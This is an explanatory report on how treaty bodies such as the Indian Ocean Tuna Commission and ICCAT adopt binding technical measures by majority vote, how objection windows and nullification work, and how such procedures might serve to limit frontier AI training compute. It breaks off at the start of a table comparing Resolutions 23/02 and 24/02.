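# Majority Votes, Objection Windows and National Duties in International Technical Bodies, and Their Use for Frontier AI

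## How a treaty body can bind states to technical rules

Several international organisations write detailed technical rules that bind their member states. Fisheries commissions set catch limits and the mesh sizes of nets. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets safety and pollution standards for ships, and other bodies deal with aviation, infectious disease and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Some of these bodies can adopt a rule by majority vote, without members having to negotiate or ratify a new treaty. The rule then binds even the outvoted members, unless they use any right of exit the founding treaty gives them. In principle, states could use the same procedure to regulate the computing power that companies use to train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

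### Consent given in advance

Majority voting appears to conflict with a basic rule of international law, that a state has only the treaty obligations it has agreed to. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that such a state must accept an obligation expressly and in writing. A 1986 convention extends the principle to treaties made with international organisations. According to the commentary *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), the drafters hardly debated the principle and argued mostly about its consequences and exceptions.

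A treaty body can bind a member that voted against a measure because the member agreed to the voting procedure when it joined, perhaps decades earlier. A state joins by ratifying the founding treaty (formally accepting it, usually after its parliament has approved). The treaty sets up the body, defines the field in which it may act, and fixes how it votes and when its decisions take effect. Each later technical measure draws its force from that original consent.

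How much authority a member gives up depends on the field the treaty covers. The agreement that established the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, a body within the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), applies to the area mapped in one annex and the species listed in another. Members have accepted future decisions only about those species in that area. The commission could not set a quota for Atlantic cod, no matter how large a majority voted for it.

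Lawyers call a treaty of this type a framework treaty. Its articles contain the institutions and general duties, while the numbers and specifications are in technical annexes or separate measures, which the body can change by a simpler procedure. Changing the articles is harder. According to i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17, 18, 19 and 81 of the IMO* (2021), an amendment to the IMO's founding treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and then acceptance by two thirds of the members, and takes effect twelve months after that. The Assembly adopted one set of amendments in November 1993, which entered into force nine years later, in November 2002, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* (1993). The amendments applied from that day to all members, including any that had never accepted them, so even changes to the articles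 relied partly on consent given in advance.

Many international technical bodies can only advise states, including most of the roughly 50 regional fishery bodies worldwide (Løbach 2020, *Regional fisheries management organizations and advisory bodies*). A body can bind states only if a treaty gives it that power. According to FAO, its Committee on Fisheries concluded in 1995 that the bodies FAO had set up under Article VI of its constitution had only limited, advisory powers, and that effective regional management might require separate agreements under Article XIV. A measure's name may not show whether it is binding. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), for example, calls its binding measures "recommendations". A government may ignore advice, but it must obey a binding measure unless it frees itself through a formal procedure in the treaty.

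States accept all this mainly because ratifying every change is too slow. IMO explains that amendments to the early shipping conventions took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two thirds, had accepted them. As the number of parties grew, changing a convention could take more acceptances than bringing it into force had. A convention that began with 25 parties and grew to 150 would need 100 acceptances for a new lifeboat standard. The long delays that followed led IMO to devise tacit acceptance. Under this method, an amendment enters into force automatically unless member states expressly reject it within a set period (Abashidze, *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*).

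Treaties in other fields are also slow to take effect. Two thirds of the World Trade Organization's 166 members took more than three years to accept its agreement on fisheries subsidies, according to PBS's *WTO global agreement aimed at reducing overfishing takes effect*. A catch limit based on this year's survey of a fish stock would be out of date by then.

### From expert advice to inspection

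A technical measure typically passes through seven steps: expert advice, a proposal, a vote, an objection window, entry into force, national law, and checking. An FAO review of practice in eleven fisheries bodies around 2003 shows how most of these steps connect.

Suppose a scientific committee finds that a tuna stock is shrinking and advises a lower catch. The advice is not binding. The committee normally reaches it by consensus, though some bodies require its report to set out all the views when the scientists disagree. One or more members then turn the advice into a proposal with specific figures, and the commission adopts or rejects it under the voting rule in its founding treaty, normally with one vote per member. Politics enters mostly at this stage. Stock assessments are uncertain, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the International Community Regulates Fisheries Across the Ocean* blames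 that uncertainty and short-term economic interests for catch limits well above what is sustainable. Pew campaigns for stricter limits, but FAO also accepts that political motives can sway the commissions and regards the technical committees as generally more objective.

Adopting a measure fixes its text, but the measure binds no one until it enters into force. The delay gives unwilling members time to lodge an objection, a formal notice that frees a member from the measure, and gives the others time to prepare their national rules. The delay was sixty days in three of the bodies in FAO's review and six months at ICCAT, where objections could extend it to eight months or longer. The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission had no objection procedure, because every decision needed unanimity. Its members could authorise the commission's director to close a fishery at two weeks' notice once the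 catch reached a given level.

When a catch limit enters into force, it binds states. It constrains skippers only once a government has written it into licences, sent out inspectors and set a penalty. In most of the fisheries commissions, a compliance committee then reviews what each member has done. A member that falls short can lose fishing opportunities or face trade restrictions, but Pew Charitable Trusts describes such consequences as rare. The commissions more often offer help with administration, partly because members often cannot supply enough information to explain what went wrong.

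The main worry about the procedure is that a majority can impose burdens on a state that sees no good reason to bear them. According to FAO, regional fishery bodies are constrained partly because some members are unwilling to delegate enough decision-making power to them. China raised a similar concern about enforcement when it signed the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, the main treaty on shared fish stocks. In its statement, reproduced by i-law, China said that action by one state's inspectors against another state's vessel involves sovereignty and must stay within what the vessel's own state has authorised.

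Unanimity would remove the worry, but it can lead to deadlock. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna, which decides by unanimity, could not agree on Japan's proposal in the mid-1990s for a higher total catch. The old limit stayed in place until 1998, when Japan began what it called experimental fishing. Australia and New Zealand regarded this as commercial fishing and took Japan to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which in 1999 ordered the parties to keep to the catch levels they had last agreed. A right of objection is the usual compromise between deadlock and compulsion. It prevents disputes, as FAO observes, but it can also seriously dilute a measure and weaken the body that adopted it. The effect of a majority vote therefore depends a good deal on how many outvoted members remain bound by it.

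### Regional fisheries management organisations

The fisheries bodies with power to bind their members are called regional fisheries management organisations (RFMOs). They exist because many valuable fish stocks cross maritime boundaries. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state controls fishing in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The nationals of every state may fish on the high seas beyond these zones. Straddling stocks, including many stocks of cod, hake and squid, live both inside and outside the zones, while highly migratory species such as tuna and swordfish range across whole oceans. A vessel on the high seas is mainly under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the state where it is registered. Each fleet keeps the full value of its catch, but all fleets share the damage to the stock, so a state that limits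 its catch alone mostly leaves more fish for its rivals.

Early fishery bodies did little about this. According to FAO, when coastal waters were at most twelve miles wide, the bodies mainly pooled research, and later set mesh sizes and closed seasons. They added catch quotas and joint inspection in the middle of the twentieth century, when it became clear that fleets were fishing some stocks at or beyond their limits. The 1982 Convention obliged states to cooperate over straddling and highly migratory stocks but set out no process for doing so. Important stocks collapsed in the following years, including cod in the northwest Atlantic and pollock in the Bering Sea, according to Swan (2024) in *United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement*. The high seas' share of the world's marine catch rose from about 5 per cent in the 1970s to more than 10 per cent in the 1980s.

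A United Nations conference worked on the problem from 1993 and adopted the Fish Stocks Agreement by consensus in August 1995. The Agreement entered into force in December 2001, after thirty ratifications, and had 93 parties in 2023, including the European Union. Swan lists thirteen regional organisations and arrangements for the stocks it covers, seven of them older than the Agreement. Their members are coastal states and states with distant-water fleets. According to the European Commission, the rules they can adopt include catch limits, technical measures, area or seasonal closures, and monitoring. Their boundaries cover more than 90 per cent of the ocean, according to Pew Charitable Trusts, but each manages only particular fisheries, and squid fishing in several regions is largely unregulated.

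Article 8 of the Agreement (United Nations, 1995) gives a fishing state a strong reason to accept an RFMO's authority. Paragraph 3 obliges states that fish a stock on the high seas, and the coastal states concerned, either to join the competent RFMO or to agree to apply its measures. Paragraph 4 restricts access to the fish covered by those measures to states that have done one or the other. Under Article 17, a state that does neither must not authorise its vessels to fish for those stocks. A party to the Agreement thus cannot lawfully stay out of an RFMO, disregard the quota and go on fishing. However, these rules bind only states that consent to them, and a state that has joined neither the Agreement nor the RFMO has not accepted the access rule or the quota.

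The right to join an RFMO is worth less when the fish are already allocated to existing members. The Agreement opens RFMOs to any state with a "real interest" in the fishery and forbids discrimination among such states, but it does not define the term, and Swan notes that its meaning is in dispute. FAO reports that the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization was open to new members around 2003, on the understanding that existing members already held all the allocated stocks. A new member could hope only for a share of other stocks, once those had recovered.

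The access rule has also not been enough to restore fish stocks. Chatham House (2007) described the hope that stronger RFMOs would rescue most of the world's fisheries, but observed that high seas fisheries had continued to decline. According to Swan, in 2023 FAO classed most of the straddling and highly migratory stocks for which it had information as either "maximally sustainably fished" or overfished. That grouping combines stocks at the sustainable limit with stocks beyond it, so it does not show how many are overfished, and the status of around 30 per cent of stocks was unknown. These findings also cannot separate the effect of the access rule from the effects of quotas that were too high or poorly enforced.

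### Training compute and frontier models

For AI, the nearest counterpart to a catch limit is a limit on computation. Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust a very large number of numerical parameters until the model performs well on a mass of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training runs on AI chips, which are processors designed to carry out many such operations at once. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest training runs link thousands of chips in data centres, which are buildings that provide the necessary power and cooling and, unlike a trawler on the high seas, stand on some state's territory.

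A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the label passes to new models as the technology advances. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a ban applies. It appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can measure a model's capabilities only once there is a model to test. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, though. Better training methods achieve the same performance with less compute, and developers can improve a model after training it. A threshold that separates frontier models from the rest in one year may not do so a few years later, so it is the sort of figure a framework treaty would leave to an annex.

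## How large a majority, and how votes are counted

### Votes needed and votes that block

A voting rule sets the share of votes that a proposal must win. If n members vote yes or no and the required share is q, the proposal needs q × n yes votes, rounded up to a whole number. The blocking minority is the smallest number of no votes that defeats the proposal, which is n minus the required yes votes, plus one. With 30 votes and a two-thirds threshold, a proposal needs 20 yes votes, and 11 no votes block it. A simple majority is an exception to this formula because it normally means more than half the votes. With 30 votes, the proposal then needs 16 yes votes, so a 15–15 tie defeats it.

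The table works this out for an invented body of 30 members, first when all of them vote and then when six abstain.

| Rule | Yes votes needed, 30 voting | Blocking minority, 30 voting | Yes votes needed, 24 voting | Blocking minority, 24 voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than one half | 16 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Two thirds | 20 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| Three quarters | 23 | 8 | 18 | 7 |
| Unanimity of votes cast | 30 | 1 | 24 | 1 |

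The columns for 24 votes apply if the treaty counts only members "present and voting", meaning those that vote yes or no. Under a two-thirds rule, six abstentions then lower the number of yes votes needed from 20 to 16. If the treaty required two thirds of all members, the proposal would still need 20, and abstaining would have the same effect as voting no. In 2023, the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission adopted a measure by 16 votes to 7, the bare minimum for two thirds, according to Schatz (2024), in *Provisions for nullification of conservation and management measures in RFMO objection procedures*.

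A quorum is the number of members that must be present for the body to make decisions. The General Fisheries Commission for the Mediterranean requires a majority of its total membership, which GFCM (2014) put at 13 members. In the invented body, the same rule gives a quorum of 16. If only 16 members attend and all of them vote, 11 yes votes make two thirds, so little more than a third of the membership can adopt a measure for everyone. A quorum of two thirds would raise the minimum attendance to 20 and the minimum yes vote to 14. It would also give opponents a second way to block a measure, because the meeting would be one member short of a quorum if 11 stayed away.

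Governments argue about how votes are counted. According to the campaign group KEI (2024), a recent treaty on design law lets the European Union cast the votes of its member states that are parties, even when those states are absent. KEI also reports that EU negotiators threatened to walk out of talks on a pandemic agreement if only parties present at the vote could be counted.

### Consensus, qualified majorities and two chambers

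Many bodies try to decide by consensus instead of voting. A fisheries convention published by the Austrian Parliament defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection made at the time the decision is taken". Strict unanimity is more demanding because every member has to vote yes. Under consensus, a member with doubts can let a measure through by staying silent, but any single member can still block it by objecting.

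Schatz counted 16 regional fisheries management organisations and similar arrangements that fall under the Fish Stocks Agreement. Eight require consensus. Of the eight that allow majority decisions, six require a two-thirds majority, including the Atlantic and Indian Ocean tuna commissions, and two require three quarters. The consensus group includes the Joint Norwegian-Russian Fisheries Commission, where the choice makes little difference because any majority of its two members is unanimous.

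The two methods often appear in the same treaty. An amendment to the ICCAT convention (text issued by the UK Government, 2023) makes consensus the general rule. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of the members voting yes or no decides. Each member has one vote, and the quorum is two thirds of all members. Schatz listed ICCAT's 2019 amendment as not yet in force in 2024. The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation sets a higher threshold of three quarters.

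A higher threshold gives little protection to a group that is permanently outnumbered. In the negotiations that created the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, sixteen participants belonged to the Forum Fisheries Agency (FFA), made up of Australia, New Zealand and Pacific island countries with rich tuna waters. The ten others included Japan, South Korea, China and Taiwan, which send fleets from far away. According to the U.S. Senate's *Convention Concerning Migratory Fish Stock in the Pacific Ocean* (2005), the participants with distant-water fleets worried that the more numerous coastal states would outvote them.

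The negotiators settled on a concurrent majority, which a proposal must win separately in each of two chambers. As WWF summarises the rule, FFA members form one chamber and all other members form the other. When consensus fails on a matter of substance, a proposal needs three quarters of the members present and voting in each chamber, and one or two opposing votes in a chamber cannot defeat it.

Counting votes in separate chambers makes a large difference. In a single chamber of 26, a three-quarters majority would be 20 votes, so the 16 FFA members would need only four allies. With separate chambers of 16 and 10, a proposal needs 12 votes in the first and 8 in the second. Three members of the smaller chamber can then block it, so three of the four Asian fleets could do so together. The provision about two or fewer votes matters only when seven or fewer members of a chamber vote. Without it,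 two members of such a chamber could block a proposal that all other members supported.

This protection does not cover the most contested decisions. Schatz notes that members still need consensus to set total allowable catches and divide them among themselves. The ozone treaty uses a related double majority, which requires a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed countries.

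The Pacific convention was itself adopted by a vote in September 2000, 19 to 2 with three abstentions, after Japan and South Korea prevented consensus. The vote could not oblige either country to join. According to the U.S. Senate document, a preparatory conference spent the following years addressing their concerns. South Korea had become a party by December 2004, and Japan expected to join in 2005.

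### Votes weighted by money, use or population

A treaty can also give some members more votes than others. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) covers several such systems. It describes itself as a rough research note and was compiled partly from conversations with language models, so its figures are only a guide to what the treaties say.

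At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic distress, votes depend mostly on each member's quota. The quota formula is based on the size of the member's economy, its openness to trade and finance, the variability of its receipts, and its reserves. Basic votes, which are equal for every member, make up about 5 per cent of the total and slightly reduce the inequality. Investment decisions need 70 per cent of the votes, while amendments and changes to quotas need 85 per cent. Any member or group with more than 15 per cent can therefore block an amendment or quota change, and the United States is the only country that can do so alone.

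Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites, weighted votes by use of the system. Under its interim agreements of 1964, an important decision needed the votes of the United States plus a further 12.5 per cent, which required at least some European support. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could get without European support, so Europe could delay a decision but not block it. The later definitive agreements replaced this with a two-thirds requirement for substantive decisions. In Forethought's account, the United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted the public relations benefit of an international organisation and gave up some control to get it.

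The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states adopt laws, counts both states and population when it votes by qualified majority. Under the Treaty of Lisbon, a qualified majority is at least 55 per cent of the member states (72 per cent in some cases), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. With 27 members, 55 per cent means 15 states. At least four states representing more than 35 per cent of the population can block a law. Requiring both a share of states and a share of population protects small states as well as large ones. Taxation and security still require unanimity.

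A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) gives an example from the first Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (1958 to 1972). France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had a quarter of Germany's votes with one two-hundredth of its population, but it had no influence on the result. Its vote could matter only if the other countries' votes in favour totalled exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

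The Banzhaf index, the usual measure of this influence, counts the possible groups of yes voters that would win with a given country and lose without it. Each of the six countries in the early Council belonged to 32 possible groups. Germany was decisive in 10 of its groups, the Netherlands in 6 and Luxembourg in none. The related Coleman index measures how easily the body as a whole can act, as the share of all possible groups that have enough votes to win. For the early Council it was 14 out of 64, or 22 per cent.

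For the hypothetical body of 30 members with one vote each, the Coleman index is 43 per cent under a simple majority, 4.9 per cent at two thirds, 0.26 per cent at three quarters and about one in a billion under unanimity. Both indices treat every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely. The figures show how quickly the share of combinations that would pass a proposal falls as the threshold rises. They do not predict how many proposals pass, because real governments negotiate until enough of them agree.

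### Why states choose different rules

In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, the legal scholars Posner and Sykes (2014) consider all the major voting systems unsatisfactory, because it is hard to make efficient decisions while protecting members' legitimate interests. They distinguish decision costs, the time and effort needed to win enough votes, from exploitation costs, the harm that a majority can do to those it outvotes. Raising the threshold increases decision costs and reduces exploitation costs. According to Forethought, they argue that states with similar interests should accept lower thresholds, since a majority of like-minded states is less likely to hurt the rest. They propose quadratic voting, in which the price of casting votes on an issue rises with the square of their number, but regard it as too unusual for early adoption.

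This reasoning assumes that members obey the result. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) examines what happens when nobody can force them to. In its model, a joint action brings each member a benefit B, but only if every member takes part. Taking part costs a supporter L, which is less than B, and an opponent H, which is more. Governments choose the voting rule before they know which side they will be on in later votes. The best rule is then to adopt an action whenever the supporters' total gains at least equal the opponents' total losses, that is, when the supporters' share of the membership is at least (H − B) / (H − L).

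Suppose B is 1, L is 0.5 and H is 2. Each supporter gains 0.5 and each opponent loses 1, so two supporters offset one opponent. The formula gives a majority of two thirds, or 20 of 30 members.

An outvoted member can save H − B, here 1, by refusing to take part. In the model, its refusal ends cooperation for good. The member therefore complies only if

H − B ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × U,

where U is the average gain it expects from each future round and δ, the discount factor, is the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one. If U is 0.1, δ must be at least about 0.91. A less patient member would defect, and the two-thirds rule would fail. Unanimity would then be the best rule available, because no one has to act against its own interest.

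Raising the threshold without requiring unanimity does not reduce the incentive to defect, because an outvoted member saves just as much by defecting whether 20 or 25 members outvoted it. The model also implies that majority rule should be more common where governments are stable, decisions are frequent and members usually agree. Maggi and Morelli's explanation for the last condition is that members who usually agree have more to lose if cooperation breaks down.

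For some values of δ, the best arrangement is to require unanimity on sensitive issues and a majority on technical ones. The Western and Central Pacific commission fits this pattern, since it requires consensus on catch totals and shares but allows a vote on most other measures. The early history of international technical unions fits it too. According to Forethought, these unions began to use majority voting in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when their narrow powers made states more willing to give up a veto.

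Two of the model's assumptions fit fishing badly. A state with a large distant-water fleet already knows that it will often oppose tight quotas, whereas the model assumes that states choose a voting rule without knowing their future interests. This makes majority voting harder for some states to accept. A catch limit can also help a fish stock even if a few members ignore it, whereas in the basic model one defector destroys the whole benefit. Majority voting is therefore less fragile in fishing than in the model once states have accepted it.

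The political scientists Blake and Payton assembled a dataset of about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, and found voting rules for 266. In Forethought's summary, roughly 45 per cent use majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted votes. Small organisations and those concerned with security are more likely to require unanimity. These patterns support parts of both theories, since unanimity is harder to reach with more members and states most fear being outvoted on security. The dataset records only one rule for each organisation, although many use different rules for different bodies and issues.

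Blake and Payton found no significant link between voting rules and how democratic the founding members were. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, looked at institutional design more broadly. They found that it was related to members' political systems in general-purpose organisations, but found no such relationship in bodies with a specific task, such as the fisheries commissions.

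### Does majority voting produce stronger rules?

Supporters of majority voting argue that consensus lets the least willing member set the terms. Suppose the 30 members would accept different cuts in their catch: one would accept at most 1 per cent, another at most 2 per cent, and so on up to 30 per cent. By consensus, they could agree on a cut of only 1 per cent. They could pass a cut of up to 8 per cent by a three-quarters vote, 11 per cent by a two-thirds vote and 15 per cent by a simple majority.

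Opting out reduces the advantage of majority voting over consensus. After a two-thirds vote for an 11 per cent cut, ten members would rather not apply it. If all ten opted out and kept their catches unchanged, while the other 20, who take half the total catch, complied, the total would fall by 5.5 per cent. This is still well above the 1 per cent cut under consensus. Majority voting would do worse than consensus only if the 20 took less than about 9 per cent of the catch, or if the ten expanded their fishing to take what the others had given up, which is a real danger in a shared fishery.

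There is little evidence from actual bodies on how voting rules affect results. Schatz reports that academic writers and the panels that review RFMOs' performance widely criticise consensus for producing weak measures and letting single members preserve the status quo, but he warns that there are no in-depth empirical studies linking RFMOs' voting rules to their effectiveness. Forethought cites a survey in which people working at international organisations rated problem-solving lower where decisions required consensus, but this measures perceptions rather than outcomes such as the condition of fish stocks. Comparing results is also difficult because states choose their voting rules. If they insist on consensus where their interests conflict most, consensus bodies will look worse even if the rule itself does no harm.

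Defenders of consensus reply that a modest rule that every member applies can achieve more than an ambitious one that several ignore. Schatz accepts that consensus is the method most likely to win every member's acceptance, and Maggi and Morelli's model gives a reason to expect better compliance. But acceptance at the meeting does not always last. The RFMOs for Antarctic waters and the south-east Atlantic decide by consensus, yet still allow members to object afterwards. A member may have missed the meeting, or its government may conclude that its delegates exceeded their instructions.

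The other reply is that the formal rule matters less than it seems, because many organisations rarely vote. Lockwood Payton (2010) observes that almost all organisations have a voting rule in their charter but often decide by consensus anyway. Forethought describes formal votes as rare at the World Bank and on the IMF's Executive Board, and WWF says consensus is the usual practice in the Western and Central Pacific. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making. Her finding fits poorly with Maggi and Morelli's prediction that organisations move from unanimity to majority voting and never back.

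A body that can vote but rarely does may still behave quite differently from one that cannot vote at all. In the example of the catch cuts, the most reluctant member of a consensus body can hold out for a cut of 1 per cent. In a body that can vote by two thirds, the same member knows that 20 others could adopt a cut of 11 per cent without it, and may settle for something in between. The minutes would record consensus in both cases, so the influence of a voting rule is hard to measure by counting votes.

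States also seem to take the possibility of being outvoted seriously. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that, among international organisations created between 1945 and 2014, clauses allowing members to leave are more common in those that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that require unanimity. Fisheries bodies show a similar pattern in whether members can object to individual measures. In Schatz's tables, seven of the eight RFMOs that can decide by majority let members lodge objections, compared with two of the eight that require consensus.

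## The objection window: leaving a measure after losing the vote

### From notification to entry into force

In most RFMOs that vote by majority, a government that loses the vote can still avoid being bound by the measure if it lodges an objection. The objection period starts on the day the secretariat sends members the adopted text, not on the day of the vote. According to Schatz, members have 50 days to object in the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), 60 days in the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), 120 days in the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) and the General Fisheries Commission for the Mediterranean (GFCM), and six months in ICCAT.

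Suppose the IOTC secretariat sends out a measure on 1 March. Members have 120 days, until 29 June, to object. If nobody does, the measure then enters into force for everyone. If one member objects on 20 June, the secretariat must tell the others immediately, and they have a further 60 days, until 28 August, to object as well. The measure binds nobody until that second period ends, and then it binds every member except the objectors. An objector can withdraw its objection at any time and is then bound at once.

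The extension is also 60 days in the Mediterranean, but only 40 in NEAFC and 20 in NAFO. ICCAT has the slowest procedure, which Global Tuna Alliance, Tuna Protection Alliance and WWF's *The misuse of objections and the impact on sustainable fisheries management* (2023) reproduces. A first objection adds 60 days to the six months. If a member objects during those 60 days, the others have at least 45 days from notification of that objection to respond. If fewer than a quarter of the members have objected by the end, ICCAT tells the objectors that their objections have no effect unless they reaffirm them within another 60 days. It could therefore take more than eleven months to know for certain whom a measure will bind.

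A member may object to a measure even if it voted for it or has lost its voting rights by failing to pay its contributions. Cooperating non-members, which have agreed to follow an RFMO's rules without joining, cannot object. Schatz calls this inequitable because it leaves them with less freedom than the members that wrote the rules.

The extension is meant to protect members from a competitor's late objection. A state may accept a cut in its fleet's catch on the understanding that rival fleets will make the same cut. If a rival objected on the last day of a fixed window, its boats could go on fishing as before while everyone else was bound. The extra time lets the others reconsider. It also allows one objection to set off several more, including from governments that supported the measure, because each new objector makes compliance less attractive for those that remain.

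Objections can also leave different members under different rules. When a new measure replaces an old one, a member that objects to the new one stays bound by the old one. The IOTC has had three measures on yellowfin tuna in force at the same time, with different catch limits for different members. Two of the Atlantic bodies, NAFO and NEAFC, let members leave a measure even after the objection window has closed. Under NAFO's rules, a member can give notice once a measure has been in force for a year, and the measure stops binding that member a year after the notice. Other members can then leave just by giving notice.

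### When enough objections cancel a measure

An ordinary objection affects only the member that lodges it. In five RFMOs, however, enough objections nullify the measure for every member, including those that did not object. The table gives the triggers and the membership figures in Schatz. The last two columns apply these rules to the current membership, and the final column assumes that every member votes yes or no.

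| Body | Objections that nullify a measure | Members | Objections needed | No votes that defeat a two-thirds vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCAT | A majority of members | 52 | 27 | 18 |
| NAFO | A majority of members | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| IOTC | More than one third of members | 30 | 11 | 11 |
| GFCM | More than one third of members | 23 | 8 | 8 |
| NEAFC | Three members | 6 | 3 | 3 |

In the last three bodies, the number of objections needed to nullify a measure equals the number of votes needed to block it at a fully attended meeting. The vote counts only members that take part, so a measure can pass because some opponents are absent. Opponents can still nullify it afterwards if there are enough of them to have blocked it with everyone present.

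NEAFC's fixed number is probably the oldest of these rules. Its 1959 treaty had 14 signatories, so three objections represented less than a quarter of them. Under that treaty, a single objection was enough to cancel a total catch limit. Three objections now represent half the membership, mainly because the European Union has replaced several separate members.

The purpose of nullification is less clear, because few records of the drafters' intentions survive. Schatz considers three possibilities. Nullification could remove measures that have lost too many participants to work, but whether a measure still works depends more on which members object than on how many. A catch limit may be useless once the one large fleet has opted out, but still quite effective after ten states without boats have done so. Nullification could also protect members that missed the deadline, but extending the deadline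 does this better. The most plausible purpose is to require a minimum level of support before a measure takes effect.

Schatz argues that cancelling a measure should take as many members as adopting or repealing one, and that objections from a third of members are too few to overturn a decision by two thirds. But a nullified measure has never entered into force, so the objections resemble a refusal to ratify more than a repeal. States often make a treaty's entry into force depend on a minimum number of participants, and nobody regards that as overturning the vote that adopted the text.

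The remaining members may still apply a nullified measure among themselves. To do so, they would need what amounts to a separate treaty, and the RFMO's compliance procedures would probably not cover it. Schatz knows of no case in which members have done this.

### Resolution 23/02

In August 2023, an RFMO nullified a measure for the first time. It covered drifting fish aggregating devices, which are rafts with long tails of rope or netting hanging below them. Fish gather under the rafts, and ships called purse seiners encircle the fish with a net. A satellite buoy reports each raft's position and often the quantity of fish beneath it. The devices also attract young tuna and other species, and can entangle sharks and turtles. SeafoodSource cites research by Imzilen and colleagues that tracked more than 80,000 devices in the Indian and Atlantic oceans. More than 40 per cent of them eventually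 drifted away from the fishing grounds.

Eleven states on or near the Indian Ocean, led by Indonesia, sponsored the proposal on which the IOTC based Resolution 23/02. The resolution, *On Management of Drifting Fish Aggregating Devices (DFADs)* (2023), would have reduced the limit on buoys per ship from 300 to 250 in 2024 and 200 in 2026, created a register of all devices, and restricted the supply vessels that tend them. The most contentious provision banned the use of the devices for 72 days a year, from 1 July to 11 September. The ban would apply from 2024 unless the commission adopted a different closure on scientific advice that year. For small island states whose economies depended on this kind of fishing, it would cover only the high seas.

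The commission met in Mombasa in February 2023. IOTC's *Report for the 6th Special Session of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission* (2023) records a secret ballot, requested by Indonesia, with 16 votes in favour, 7 against and one abstention. The abstention did not count, so the proposal needed two thirds of 23 votes, or 15.33, which meant it passed with exactly the 16 votes required. If one supporter had voted no, the proposal would have failed with 15 votes to 8, or 65 per cent. If the same supporter had abstained, it would still have passed, because 15 of 22 is 68 per cent.

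European fishing companies and the campaigners who opposed them described this result differently. Europêche's *Coastal states seriously concerned by IOTC's vote for a FAD ban* (2023), from the main trade body for EU fishing companies, stressed that only 16 of 30 members had voted in favour. Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation charity, emphasised the two-thirds majority and accused the EU of acting against the majority's wishes. Both figures are correct, and the treaty uses both kinds of count, votes cast for adopting a measure and all members for nullifying one.

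According to Agence Europe's *EU expected to object to February IOTC measures*, the EU's stated objection was that some of the provisions were unworkable and others placed a disproportionate burden on purse seiners, without specific scientific advice to support them. The sponsors' text requested advice on a closure from the scientific committee, but the 72-day ban would apply by default if that advice did not lead to an agreement.

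IOTC's *Communication from Comoros* (2023) relayed the first objection that February. Oman, Kenya, Seychelles, the Philippines, the EU, France (for its overseas territories) and Tanzania followed. Kenya had been the proposal's lead sponsor until it withdrew on the opening day of the meeting. Somalia, another sponsor, also objected in March, but circulars from IOTC (2023) show it withdrew its objection less than two weeks later.

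The 60-day extension decided the outcome. The first window ended on 9 June, 60 days before the final deadline of 8 August. IOTC (2023) circulated an objection from Mauritius on 24 July and objections from Thailand and South Korea on 8 August, the last possible day. At most eight of the eventual objections can therefore have arrived in the first window, too few to cancel the measure. Yemen also objected in July but then withdrew its objection.

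The official notice from IOTC (2023) lists 11 objections among 30 members. Article IX(6) of the treaty requires objections from "more than one-third of the Members" to nullify a measure. Ten objections, exactly one-third, would have left the measure in force for the other 20 members, but the eleventh removed it for all 30. The vote and the nullification each succeeded with the smallest number the rules allowed.

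At least one government must have voted for the measure and then objected to it. All 11 objectors were among the 26 members at the meeting in Mombasa. The no votes and the one abstention total eight, and two other members did not cast a valid vote. Even if all ten of these members later objected, that leaves one objector that voted yes. The ballot was secret, so the objectors that voted yes cannot be identified.

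Relatively few members had purse seiners that used the devices, and Schatz points out that their objections alone would have removed most of the measure's practical effect. The rest of the 11 objections came from members whose fleets the measure would not have affected. Nullifying the measure therefore made little immediate difference to fishing, but it prevented the remaining states from keeping the measure as a binding standard that objectors might later accept.

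In May 2024 the commission adopted a replacement, IOTC's *Resolution 24/02 On Management of Drifting Fish Aggregating Devices (FADs)*. The facilitators' draft, IOTC's *On Management of Drifting Fish Aggregating Devices (FADs)* (2024), names both sponsors of the earlier proposal (South Africa, Indonesia and the Maldives) and members that had objected to it (South Korea and the EU).

| Subject | Proposal behind Resolution 23/02 | Resolution 24/02 |
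|---|---|---|
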